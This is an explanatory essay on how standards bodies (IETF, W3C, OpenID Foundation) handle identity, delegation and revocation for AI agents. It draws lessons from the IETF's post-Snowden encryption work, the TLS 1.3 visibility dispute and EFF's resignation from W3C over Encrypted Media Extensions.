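# Safety and civil-society participation in standards bodies for AI agents

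## How standards bodies work and what they are deciding about agents

A technical standard is a published specification precise enough that products built from it independently can work together. Browsers and web servers use one standard, HTTP, to request and send pages. Another, OAuth, usually underlies the screen that asks whether an app may read your calendar. A few organisations, called standards bodies, write most of the specifications on which the Internet and the Web run. Since about 2025, several of them have taken up AI agents, meaning software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools and services, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. They are working out how an agent identifies itself, how it proves whom it acts for, and how that person can revoke its authority. Company engineers do most of this work, but nearly all of it is open to outsiders, including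 academics, digital-rights groups and AI safety researchers.

### Why companies follow voluntary rules

Most of these standards have no legal force. Companies follow them because the alternative is a separate connector for every pair of products. At a session of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in July 2026, the implementer Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of moving messages, and the "n-squared" quantity of custom glue that results. Ten agents that each have to reach ten travel sites need a hundred connectors, or twenty implementations of one shared protocol. (His remarks come from IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that the session's co-chair Orie Steele compiled with an AI agent from the note-takers' record, so the names in it are provisional.)

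Businesses that deal with agents also have a reason to want standards. Only 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. Agents often sign in as the customer and click through pages meant for people, so the business has no standard way to know what the customer approved. In October 2026 Meta and Sierra, a customer-service AI company, announced an open protocol to fix this, the Personal Agent Protocol or "Poppy", with OpenAI and Visa among its design partners. Its sessions run on OAuth, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, so even a company-led protocol depends on what the IETF decided about OAuth.

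A standard is also hard to change once people have deployed it, because every implementation has to change. At the July session Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities around two existing protocols, neither of them two years old, would "re-plumb" onto a new IETF one. He meant the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created to connect AI models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created so that agents could communicate with one another. A later revision can add a safeguard as an optional field, but a service that never upgrades will ignore the field, and people will still want their agents to do business with it. A change that takes one e-mail to request while a specification is a draft can require an industry-wide migration three years later. This is the main argument for outsiders to take part early, although at that stage nobody knows which drafts will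 matter.

### Three bodies and their rules

The IETF maintains Internet protocols, including HTTP and OAuth. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets standards for the Web, such as those for page styling and accessibility. The OpenID Foundation is smaller and deals with digital identity. Many "sign in with" buttons use its best-known standard, OpenID Connect.

| | IETF | W3C | OpenID Foundation |
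|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Anyone, as an individual | Member organisations and invited experts; anyone in a community group | Anyone who signs an agreement may contribute; members also vote |
| Who writes | Working groups | Working groups | Working groups |
| Who decides | Chairs judge rough consensus; the steering group approves | Chairs judge consensus; member organisations review the result | The group agrees a text; members vote on it |
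| How dissent is registered | An objection that the group must answer, then an appeal | A formal objection, which W3C must consider and answer | An objection in the group, or a vote against |

The IETF has no membership. Participants speak for themselves, though they give their employer's name at the microphone. Anyone may post an Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing until a group adopts it. Hood posted one for an agent protocol, AGTP, as an independent submission, and a newcomer could easily mistake it for the IETF's position.

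Before forming a working group, the committee that writes a specification, the IETF usually holds a trial session called a BoF ("birds of a feather"). Suresh Krishnan of Cisco requested the July session, "agentproto", on 17 May, according to the document history of Krishnan (2026), *Agent Communication Protocols*. The request was approved on 11 June, and the session took place in Vienna on 23 July. The proposers wanted a protocol to carry the context of a conversation between agents as it moves across companies and devices. In a show of hands, attendees favoured forming a working group by 154 to 51 but rejected the proposed scope by 124 to 38. One of the proposers, Laurent Ciavaglia, had to remind people that "correct" and "complete" are different questions. While 137 people offered to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the result, which may be the more important figure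 if a standard depends on adoption.

None of those votes was binding. The chairs took the results to the mailing list, where people who had not gone to Vienna could still object. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, decides whether to create a group after asking for public comment. IETF's *WG Review* (2026) is a typical call for comments, in which anyone could comment until 23 February on a proposed group for the protocol used by the social network Bluesky.

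Once formed, a group works by rough consensus. The chairs judge whether the group has answered each objection instead of counting formal votes. One person with a sound technical argument can therefore hold up a text that fifty people like, and numbers alone should not be enough to push a text through. Anyone who thinks the chairs have judged wrongly can appeal to the area director, then to the IESG, then to the Internet Architecture Board. Finished documents go to the whole IETF for a last round of comment before the IESG approves them. A separate arm, the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), hosts research groups that study longer-range questions and publish their findings but set no standards. One of them studies standard-setting itself, and IETF's *rasprg* (2025) announces its November 2025 meeting.

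Companies, universities and non-profits join W3C as members and send people to its working groups, and chairs can also invite experts whose employers are not members. Any participant can register a formal objection, and the specification does not advance until W3C has considered and answered it. W3C can still reject the objection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for example, fought a copy-protection standard through to an appeal, lost, and resigned.

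W3C also has community groups, which anyone may join for free, and nearly all of its agent work happens there. Their names mislead people, because a "protocol community group" does not write W3C standards. One such group said so in its draft charter, which W3C's *For review* (2026) put forward for adoption on 19 June "absent sustained objection". The group produces a report, which can become a Recommendation, W3C's word for a standard, only if a working group takes it up and the member organisations are then consulted.

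The OpenID Foundation makes the same distinction. Its working groups write specifications, while its community groups discuss issues, find gaps and pass them on to a working group or a partner body, according to the foundation's *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI*. Its AI community group is open to organisations and individuals who sign a participation agreement, according to the foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group*. An academic could easily join, but influencing a final text requires a place in the working group that takes up the idea. Formal openness is also a poor guide to who attends, because attendance depends largely on fees, travel and, above all, working hours.

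### One booking, and the terms it needs

Suppose a woman has a job interview in another city and asks an agent to book a flight and one night in a hotel for at most $900 in total. The agent books the flight and passes the hotel booking to a second agent that specialises in hotels. The woman is the human principal, the person on whose authority both agents act.

When the airline receives the request, it has to establish who is making it, which is called authentication. This covers both the traveller and the software, since each has an identity. The software's identity is ambiguous because thousands of travellers may run the same agent product, and the airline might need to recognise either the product or the particular copy running for this customer. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that two IETF groups discussed this confusion in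 November 2026, and that OAuth's older identifiers have not always distinguished the product from the copy.

Authorization is the separate decision about what the requester may do, such as see her past bookings or charge her card. Knowing which software is asking does little to determine what it may do. Conversely, the airline can confirm that an agent has permission to buy one ticket without learning who gave the permission, which matters for privacy.

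The traveller delegated part of her authority to the first agent, which delegated a smaller part to the second. Under the rule of attenuation, each party in the chain holds no more authority than the one before it, so the hotel agent might get $400 and no access to the airline account. But Justin Richer argued at the Vienna session that, in practice, attenuation often expands rights within a limited scope. For instance, a hotel agent might see trade prices that the traveller cannot.

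Each of these steps needs a credential, which is evidence that the other side can check. Her password is the crudest kind, because an agent that holds it can do everything she can, and the airline cannot tell the two apart. An OAuth token is better because it can carry limits and an expiry date. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement that its holder can present to others. In a November 2026 webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank compared it to a sealed letter of authority. She said the service can instead check a grant of authority by keeping the record itself or by asking an authoritative outside register at the moment of the transaction.

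Eichholtzer also rated how well existing government identity systems could support such a booking if the service were a public one. The rating was strong for authenticating the person who approves the action and partial for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts. The check that a specific action falls within the agent's authority, which would stop the agent from spending $1,200, was still "to be built".

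Suppose the interview moves online and the traveller wants to withdraw the agents' authority before it expires, which is called revocation. She has to reach a hotel agent she has never dealt with. At the same Vienna session, Pamela Dingle listed revocation among the items that might be missing from the charter, because a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. The traveller may instead want to cancel the hotel and keep the flight. The proposers used a very similar case to argue that existing protocols do not handle cancellation across several parties.

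Traceability and linkability are also in tension. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct afterwards who authorised an action and which agents it passed through. Linkability means that different services can tell that separate actions belong to the same person.

### Who is working on what

No single body is in charge of standards for AI agents. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a session the IETF held in March purely to take stock of existing efforts. IETF slides for the later Vienna session listed neighbouring efforts that the group could coordinate with but not direct. By the start of December 2026, the main efforts stood as follows.

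- OAuth Working Group, IETF: what an agent may do with someone's account. Active; it met jointly with WIMSE in November.
- WIMSE Working Group, IETF: identity for running programs, agents included. Active.
- Web Bot Auth Working Group, IETF: cryptographic proof of which automated client is visiting a website. Active in October, according to Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*.
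- AUDIT, IETF: records of delegation and of what agents did. It held a BoF in November with a draft charter, and the IETF agenda set aside half an hour for arguing over scope.
- agentproto, IETF: context that follows a conversation between agents. It had no charter when it met in July, and the redrafting went to the mailing list.
- DAWN, IETF: how agents find one another. It held a BoF in July. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, reports that the charter did not pass, but the site bills its reporters as "minds", and the outcome needs better confirmation.
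- AI Agent Protocol Community Group, W3C: protocols for agents to discover, identify and work with one another. It was still meeting in July, as W3C's *public-agentprotocol* archive for July 2026 shows.
- Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group, W3C: agent credentials, trust levels and revocation. W3C's *Proposed Group* announced the proposal in April.
- AI Identity Management Community Group, OpenID Foundation: use cases and gaps. Active; this year it has been organising a test of MCP security across vendors, according to OpenID Foundation's *Latest Blogs*.
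- MCP and A2A, both now at the Linux Foundation, an umbrella for open-source projects. MCP's Agents Working Group became an interest group on 16 October, as Lane (2026), in *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension*, reports.

Governments are considering the same questions. The US standards agency NIST asked for comments on agent identity in February and received about 650 responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026); most respondents who addressed standards preferred adapting existing ones to writing new ones. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, has opened a focus group on trust and identity for agents that anyone with a free account may join.

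### Two kinds of public-interest participant

Public-interest participants take part on behalf of civil-society, consumer, academic or safety organisations rather than vendors, operators or governments. Their priorities differ. Civil-society groups mostly defend privacy, free expression and consumers, while AI safety researchers mostly want agents to be controllable and accountable, so that a person can see what an agent did and stop it, and someone is responsible for any damage.

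They also differ over which harms come first. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington digital-rights group, noted that industry proposals for outside evaluation mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Safety researchers may find the standards bodies' remit disappointingly narrow. The agentproto draft charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope, over Altanai Bisht's objection. Such standards can limit what an agent can reach and specify who can cut it off, but they do little about how it behaves within those limits.

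Safety and civil-society participants want the same thing on much of the detail. Narrow delegation keeps the traveller's other accounts private and limits the damage a malfunctioning agent can do. Fast revocation helps with both.

Traceability is harder. If the hotel agent books a suite for $700, someone needs a record of the whole chain to work out whether the traveller, the first agent's maker or the second agent's maker pays. Naveed Ihsanullah argued in Vienna that because sessions end and credentials expire, an audit trail is worth building only if it leads to someone who was responsible. A safety researcher would probably agree, but the same record can also connect the flight, the hotel and the interview to one named woman. Flanagan gives a similar example of an agent asked to find a flight that suits its user's medical condition and gets her to an interview without the employer finding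 out. Those instructions reveal much more than a list of the websites she visited would.

As a partial answer, Nicholas Jones suggested in the session's chat that one organisation could pass trust in a request to the next without passing on the requester's identity. In the booking, the airline and the hotel could each receive a different pseudonym for the traveller, and a third party could keep the list that matches the two in case of a dispute. A safety researcher and a privacy advocate are likely to disagree about who should keep that list and for how long, because the researcher wants quick answers after an accident and the advocate expects governments to demand the list.

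## The IETF's response to mass surveillance after 2013

Privacy advocates expect governments to demand records of this kind partly because of the surveillance that newspapers revealed in 2013. On 6 June that year The Guardian ran the first of many articles based on documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The articles described secret court orders, taps on communications lines, and the bulk collection of data on who contacted whom and when. Within a year the IETF had adopted a policy of designing protocols to resist such surveillance. By 2018 it had also finished a new version of the Web's main encryption protocol, over the objections of banks that wanted to keep reading their own traffic.

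### The refusal of 2000

The IETF had already faced a related question around 1999, when it had to decide whether to build wiretapping functions into its protocols, as some countries require of telephone networks. Its leadership refused in May 2000, in *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (RFC 2804). RFCs are the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards and policies. The reasons were mostly practical. Laws differ between countries while a protocol has to work in all of them, and a built-in access point makes a protocol more complex and so harder to secure. The leadership took no position on whether wiretapping was right.

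The IETF's refusal to add an access point for surveillance did not protect unencrypted traffic. In 2013 that included most of the Web and most e-mail passing between mail servers, so an agency with a tap on the line could read it without the IETF's help.

### From the disclosures to RFC 7258

Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin, then one of the IETF's security area directors, recounts the IETF's response in his essay for Farrell, Badii and colleagues' *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*. Participants agreed informally at the July 2013 meeting in Berlin that they had to do more, and in August the IETF opened a mailing list to sort through proposals. In November, participants discussed "hardening the Internet" at a crowded plenary during the IETF's 88th meeting in Vancouver, and a birds-of-a-feather (BoF) session on specific measures followed. The cryptographer Bruce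 Schneier, who had helped The Guardian interpret the Snowden documents, spoke in Vancouver and remembers the indignation in the room. A workshop in London early in 2014 drew 150 engineers and needed a waiting list.

The IETF's policy is RFC 7258, Farrell and Tschofenig's *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (2014). It is six pages long, and the final round of comment produced more than 1,000 e-mails. Most people agreed with the message, and the controversy was over whether to write it into the IETF's own rules. The Register's *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014) called the result a "small step down the long, long road" of protecting users.

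Farrell and Tschofenig used "attack" to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the people communicating, without their agreement. The motive is irrelevant, because a spy agency, an advertiser and a criminal can all use the same techniques, and a protocol cannot block one of them while admitting another. Farrell and Tschofenig also considered it unacceptable to make networks unmanageable to prevent surveillance, and conceded that the IETF does not control what companies deploy.

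Under RFC 7258, any participant may ask the people writing a specification whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to their work and, if so, how they have considered it. They need a good answer, but the specification does not need a dedicated section on the subject. This helps objectors, who no longer have to begin by persuading engineers that surveillance is their problem. The policy also has more authority than the refusal of 2000, which the leadership issued in its own name, because RFC 7258 went through the whole IETF as a consensus document.

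### Turning a policy into engineering

The IETF had begun work on privacy guidance well before the first disclosures. RFC 6973, *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, came out a month after them, in July 2013. Its lead author, Alissa Cooper, worked at the Center for Democracy & Technology. RFC 6973 lists questions for protocol designers, such as which identifiers a protocol exposes, who can observe them, how long they last, and whether someone could use them to connect separate actions. For the traveller's booking, a designer would have to ask whether the airline and the hotel receive the same identifier for her. Farzaneh Badii, a human rights specialist who wrote another of the essays in the ten-year collection, points out that the Center's staff were holding privacy workshops and had a seat on the Internet Architecture Board before the Snowden disclosures.

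RFC 7624 followed in 2015 with a threat model, a description of what an attacker can do. Richard Barnes, Schneier and their co-authors first worked out how much an observer could learn by seeing every packet, without altering traffic or breaking encryption. They then added the methods in the leaked documents, including obtaining keys from companies. An attacker who copies a server's long-lived key once can read its traffic for as long as the key is in use. If the keys change with every connection, the attacker must keep obtaining new ones, which takes more effort and is easier to notice.

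Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts Web connections, allowed both arrangements. According to Farrell, work on a new version, TLS 1.3, started in 2014 mainly because researchers had found attacks on the older ones. Snowden's disclosures were therefore only part of the reason for removing static RSA key exchange, a change that turned out to matter a great deal for surveillance. Farrell credits Snowden fairly directly for a different feature, which hides more of the opening exchange from observers.

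### Why recorded traffic stays unreadable

A browser and a server need a shared secret before they can encrypt anything. With static RSA, they obtained it as follows.

1. The server kept a long-lived private key and published the matching public key.
2. The browser chose a random secret, encrypted it with the public key and sent it.
3. The server decrypted it with the private key, and both sides derived the session's keys from it.

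An agency that recorded the connection also recorded the encrypted secret. It could not read the session at the time. But if it obtained the private key two years later, through a break-in or a court order, it could decrypt the secret and read that session and every other session it had recorded under the same key.

TLS 1.3 replaced this with ephemeral Diffie-Hellman for ordinary connections. Small numbers show how it works.

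1. Both sides use two public numbers, say 23 and 5.
2. The browser picks a private number, 7. It raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
3. The server picks a private number, 3, does the same and sends 10.
4. The browser raises 10 to the power 7, and the server raises 17 to the power 3. Dividing by 23 leaves both with 14, which is their shared secret.
5. Both sides delete their private numbers, and they delete the session's keys when they have finished.

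The eavesdropper has recorded 23, 5, 17 and 10, but not 7, 3 or 14. It could find the missing numbers by trying every possibility, but no known method is practical for numbers of the size TLS uses, except with a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built. The server still has a long-lived key, but uses it only to sign the exchange to prove its identity. A thief who takes that key can impersonate the server from then on but cannot use it to decrypt old recordings. Cryptographers call this property forward secrecy.

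### The banks' campaign for "visibility"

Many companies depended on the old weakness. Banks encrypted traffic inside their own data centres and sent copies to monitoring devices that held the servers' private keys. Those devices could not decrypt TLS 1.3 traffic.

On 22 September 2016 Andrew Kennedy wrote to the TLS working group on behalf of BITS, the technology policy division of a US trade association that represented about 100 of the country's 150 largest financial companies. He said that the law obliged banks to keep brokers' messages in readable form and that their engineers needed decrypted traffic to trace a failed transaction through many systems. He asked the group to delay its final round of comments until it had a solution. He also argued that the alternatives were inadequate. Monitoring software on employees' computers was a poor way to supervise brokers, he said, because the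 person under supervision holds the computer. Exporting each session's keys would not scale on busy servers, since nobody knows in advance which session will matter, and decrypting and re-encrypting traffic in transit would add delay at every monitoring point.

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson refused the request, replying that the specification was at its fifteenth draft and that RSA had disappeared "about a dozen drafts ago". Another participant asked why a bank that could store entire encrypted sessions could not store a few dozen bytes of key for each. When Nalini Elkins suggested bringing in the companies' network operations staff, Rich Salz, in the thread *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* (2016), answered that nothing had ever stopped them, since participation was "as simple as joining a mailing list". Salz was right that the rules let anyone take part, but BITS still lost badly because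 it arrived late, despite having money, large members and a detailed technical case. A small charity that discovers a specification at its fifteenth draft is unlikely to do better.

The operators stayed, and in November 2016 Fenter and Witty asked the IETF, in *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center*, to work with them on a standard solution. In July 2017 Green, Droms and colleagues made a concrete proposal in *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3*. The server would keep reusing one private number, the 3 in the example above, and give a copy to the monitoring devices. Browsers would not need to change.

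Farrell called this the "wiretapping draft" and collected rebuttals to present at the July meeting in Prague. In their slides, *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Network Ops* (2017), the proponents described the design as a server setting for use only inside data centres, with a key that operators should replace periodically. Farrell's label did not quite fit RFC 2804, which defined wiretapping as delivery to a third party without the knowledge of either side, because the bank's server knows. The proposal was harder to defend under RFC 7258, because the person at the other end of the connection had not agreed. At the end of the session the chairs asked people to hum for or against working on the problem, and Russ Housley reported that the room was evenly split.

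In March 2018 Housley returned with a version that required the client's consent, set out in Housley and Droms's *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (2018). The client would signal that it accepted monitoring, and the server would then attach the session's secrets to its reply, encrypted so that only holders of a particular private key could open them. According to the IETF's minutes of the London session, Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union asked whether the client could know with whom the server shared the key. Ted Lemon warned that governments might require operators to hand the keys over. Farrell wanted the design to undergo the same kind of formal security analysis as TLS 1.3. Kathleen Moriarty asked whether it could be confined to connections between servers inside a data centre, and was told that this would not be fruitful. The hum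 showed "no consensus to adopt", and the IETF published TLS 1.3 that August without a visibility option.

The outcome depended largely on the consensus rule. RSA had already been removed, so the operators needed consensus to bring back something like it, while their opponents only had to prevent consensus. If RSA had still been in the draft in 2017, the even split in Prague might well have preserved it.

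### ETSI's variant

In November 2018 ETSI, a European standards body with more than 850 member organisations, announced "Enterprise TLS", which it described as "created by industry, for industry". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says BITS took the idea to ETSI after the IETF turned it down. The design reuses the server's private number, much as the 2017 draft did. It is "1-sided" under the definition in ETSI's *Middlebox Security Protocol* (2019), because one endpoint switches on monitoring and the other can refuse only by ending the connection. The server's certificate is supposed to disclose the arrangement, but an optional variant omits the notice where the operator has informed people in some other way.

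EFF mainly worried that public websites would adopt the weaker version, deliberately or by accident. It argued that a bank could log what it needs on its own servers. Housley and Droms had already rejected logging, arguing that developers cannot anticipate every fault and that administrators turn off much of the logging to save resources.

In December 2018 the IETF's security area directors protested to ETSI, mainly about the name of its protocol, because reusing a key made it a different protocol from TLS. In January 2019 ETSI agreed to rename it Enterprise Transport Security but defended its purpose and kept the design. By August 2020, Fenter's *TLS 1.3 Operational Challenges* was recommending it to NIST as the solution for data centres. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025), the guide NIST later published, covers several ways for companies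 to inspect traffic. Souppaya, Housley, staff of monitoring vendors and others wrote its February 2025 draft. The operators thus obtained official guidance for their own data centres, while TLS 1.3 kept forward secrecy for everyone else.

### Why the change succeeded

The disclosures explain the timing of the IETF's response well. The IETF held a plenary five months after the first article and had a formal policy after eleven. Badii thinks that encrypting DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address, would have seemed too expensive or unnecessary before 2013. The disclosures explain the outcome of the TLS dispute less well, since they were four or five years old by then and half the room in Prague was willing to work on visibility.

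Having respected insiders also helped, though less than it might seem. Farrell sat on the committee that approves IETF documents, and an outsider would have struggled to get a text through 1,000 e-mails of discussion. But the losing side of the TLS dispute had insiders of at least equal standing. Housley had chaired both the IETF and the Internet Architecture Board, and Matthew Green is a cryptographer well known for criticising the NSA. Their standing probably helped the operators get a hearing at meeting after meeting, which BITS had failed to do by letter.

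The remaining explanation is that large technology companies wanted encryption for their own reasons. In an interview relayed by Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?*, Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union recalled that the government had been siphoning data from unencrypted points inside the companies' networks. Encryption protected the companies as well as their users, and the companies could adopt it with little difficulty. Google had turned on forward secrecy for its main services in 2011, and Dave Garrett told BITS in 2016 that many sites, including Facebook, already preferred it.

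There is little direct evidence that this decided the TLS dispute. Venafi's *TLS 1.3 Visibility Extension Proposal* relays a Microsoft manager's description of banks pushing for a decryption option and the technology sector refusing. This is one person's secondhand account, and the split may have been less clear than it suggests, since Ralph Droms gave Google as his affiliation on the visibility draft.

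Commercial interest probably was not needed to pass RFC 7258 in 2014, but it seems to have had a large influence on which parts of the policy companies put into practice. More than 90% of e-mail between mail servers is now encrypted, which Farrell attributes to significant effort by the major mail services and software developers. An attempt to encrypt traffic on carriers' internal networks failed for lack of interest. Commercial tracking also fits the RFC's definition of pervasive monitoring, and Farrell calls many advertising schemes "egregious examples" of it, yet the IETF has done little about them. Part of the reason is technical, since no Internet protocol can stop companies from sharing data behind the scenes. But Farrell also thinks engineers are much less annoyed by surveillance that is legal and done by major employers of engineers.

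### Putting end users first

The TLS dispute was about whose needs should count, a question RFC 7258 settled only for surveillance. In August 2020 the Internet Architecture Board published a more general answer, RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*, by Mark Nottingham. He wrote that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. He used the term "end users" for the people whose activities a protocol ultimately supports, so the end user of a protocol for managing routers is whoever uses the network, not the administrator. By the same reasoning, the end user of a protocol between two booking agents is the traveller, not the company that runs either agent.

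RFC 8890 is advice from the board, not an IETF consensus, so a working group can decline to follow it. Nottingham also urged engineers to consult affected people outside the IETF instead of guessing at their needs. His principle alone would not have settled the TLS dispute, because Kennedy had also invoked the banks' customers, who want their bank to catch fraud and also want private connections.

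## The Electronic Frontier Foundation's resignation from W3C over copy protection

Three years before RFC 8890, W3C settled a dispute in which both sides claimed to be defending users. Film studios, Netflix and several browser makers wanted a standard way to play copy-protected video on the Web. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) first opposed the work, then offered to accept it if W3C's members promised not to sue people who studied or adapted the software. On 18 September 2017 W3C published the standard, Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), without that promise, and EFF resigned the same day.

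### What Encrypted Media Extensions does

Studios generally release expensive films online only with digital rights management (DRM), technology that controls what customers can do with a file after they receive it. Browsers used to need a plug-in, such as Adobe Flash or Microsoft Silverlight, to play these films. In February 2012 several W3C members proposed a common interface to replace the plug-ins, according to W3C (2016). Halpin (2017), in *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM*, credits the proposal to Netflix. He worked for W3C during the dispute and resigned over it, so he knew the process well but was not neutral.

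When someone presses play on a protected film, the software goes through these steps.

1. The browser detects that the video is encrypted and notifies the web page.
2. The page checks which decryption system the browser has, such as Google's Widevine or Microsoft's PlayReady.
3. That system's decryption module generates a request for a licence, and the page forwards it to the streaming service's server.
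4. The server returns a licence with the keys.
5. The page passes the licence to the module, which decrypts the film.

W3C standardised the interface between the page and the module but not the module itself, and the module's maker keeps its code secret. Unlike an eavesdropper on a TLS connection, a film's viewer has to receive the key, even though she is the person the studio wants to stop from copying the film. The code is secret because the module has to use the key on her computer while hiding it from her.

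W3C required browsers to support one simple system, Clear Key, which any developer can build. It leaves the keys readable in the browser, so studios have little use for it. A new browser could follow every W3C standard and still be unable to play a Netflix film, because its developer would also need permission to use one of the closed modules. EFF complained about this after the dispute.

### Why researchers were at legal risk

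Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids people to bypass DRM even when they have a lawful reason. Someone who does it commercially faces up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence. Companies can also bring civil suits. The European Union, Canada and other jurisdictions have similar laws.

These laws affect security research because a description of a flaw in a DRM system can help someone break it. The DMCA has exemptions for research, but Halpin considers them hard to rely on. Researchers may report a flaw to the company that made the system, but they risk liability if the information spreads in a way that might help infringers, even if the company never fixes the flaw. Halpin cites Hewlett-Packard's 2002 threats against a group called Snosoft.

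Much of the harm never reaches court. With one of its formal objections, EFF submitted testimony from Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with type 1 diabetes. On his lawyer's advice, he had not studied the software of several medical devices, including insulin pumps. He did not trust the untested pumps, so he injected himself by needle many times a day. Google's DRM system Widevine, which it bought in 2010, may be a similar case. According to EFF, no independent researcher closely examined how well it worked until 2016, when David Livshits of Ben-Gurion University in Israel found it trivial to circumvent. Israel is one of the few countries that do not ban breaking DRM. One would expect the first close study to come from such a country if bans elsewhere had deterred other researchers, though a single example cannot establish that they did.

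### From opposition to a covenant

EFF had taken part in W3C's work as an invited expert. In May 2013 it announced that it had become a full member to fight EME and had filed a formal objection to the draft charter of the HTML working group. It argued that W3C would for the first time be designing technology to take control of a browser away from its user. At the end of September, Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor and then W3C's Director, ruled that protected video was within the group's scope. Netflix began using EME later that year.

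EFF then looked for a compromise, and by early 2016 it had one modelled on W3C's patent policy. Members who work on a W3C standard promise not to enforce their patents against people who implement it. EFF proposed a similar promise, which it called a covenant, about anti-circumvention law. Everyone in the working group would give up the right to sue under the DMCA's anti-circumvention rules, or similar laws elsewhere, over three kinds of act:

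- breaking an implementation of EME
- publishing an implementation that did not comply with the specification
- disclosing a vulnerability in the specification or in an implementation

Under EFF's proposal, companies could still sue for copyright infringement. Bruce Schneier and Matthew Green endorsed it. EFF argued that companies that thought the DMCA did not apply to EME had nothing to lose by signing, since the promise would matter only if they were wrong.

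The terms of EFF's offer are not entirely clear. The text attached to its objection ruled out anti-circumvention suits over EME, even against someone who had also infringed copyright. EFF's later descriptions, including the one in its resignation letter, allowed such suits when combined with another legal claim, which a studio would find much easier to accept. According to W3C's June 2016 account, *Perspectives on security research, consensus and W3C Process*, members voted on a version different from the public one, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what they turned down.

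The two sides also disagree about whether the members properly considered the covenant. W3C described a task force lasting several months, hundreds of e-mails and a "large majority" opposed to the covenant. EFF and Halpin said W3C never put it to a formal vote of the members. The discussions were confidential to members, so both accounts are hard to check. W3C let the work continue in April 2016. When EFF's representative, the writer Cory Doctorow, tried to raise the covenant in the working group, its chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, said it was outside the group's charter.

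### The Director's decision and the members' vote

W3C asked its members to review the finished EME specification in March 2017. On 28 June, Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, which had a record of working on privacy inside the IETF, suggested a much narrower covenant that would protect only people looking for privacy and security flaws. He counted about 23 objections to EME and thought they gave the Director firm grounds to act.

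EFF turned this down within hours. In his reply, Doctorow (2017) welcomed it as only the second meaningful compromise anyone had offered, but could not support it because it left out people who adapt video for disabled viewers and companies that build competing players. EFF later wrote that Netflix's representative had taken only minutes to dismiss a proposal to protect disclosures about EME's privacy safeguards, apparently the same proposal. The narrow covenant might well have failed anyway, but it had hardly any chance without EFF's backing.

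Berners-Lee issued his decision on 6 July. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) grouped the objections under seven headings. He accepted some points and had the editors gather the privacy and security constraints on decryption modules into one section. He overruled the objection about the covenant, reasoning that members had strongly supported starting the work without one and that a minority should not now block it. W3C made a non-binding recommendation that companies not use the DMCA against researchers.

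Three days later, Harry Halpin replied by e-mail that the number of objections meant there was no consensus to publish EME either (Halpin, 2017). He had a point, but as in the TLS dispute at the IETF, the side that had to change the existing plan lost. W3C's members had chartered EME without conditions, so EFF needed agreement to add one.

EFF appealed on 12 July, withdrew the appeal for procedural reasons, and refiled it on 21 July. An appeal needs the support of 5% of the membership to reach a ballot, and this one, the first in W3C's history, had that support by the end of the month. In its notice, EFF (2017) asked W3C to poll members on whether to negotiate a covenant before publication. Instead, as Mercier (2017) had announced for W3C, the ballot asked them to approve or reject the Director's decision, or to abstain, so members who wanted both the standard and the covenant could not vote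 for that.

The ballot ended in mid-September. W3C (2017) reported that 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. That is 58% of those who voted, or 65% without the abstentions. Halpin counted 475 W3C members that July, so about three in five did not vote at all. EFF took the 58% as evidence that W3C had abandoned consensus. The majority was clear, but unusually thin for an organisation that tries to decide by agreement.

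### Whether the technology would have shipped anyway

Berners-Lee had defended his position in February 2017 in W3C's *On EME in HTML5*, arguing that W3C had no power to forbid anything. If it refused to standardise EME, browser makers would build it elsewhere, or studios would move their films to apps, set-top boxes and game consoles. He thought most of these alternatives would be worse for viewers. A phone app can record which parts of a film someone watches and may persuade them to share their calendar too. In a browser, the DRM module can run in a sandbox that limits what it can reach, so the publisher learns less about the viewer.

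EFF argued that Netflix could not realistically abandon the Web, because every potential customer has a browser and only existing customers have the app. It also thought the companies would have struggled to agree on DRM without W3C, whose patent policy stopped any one of them from demanding payment from the rest.

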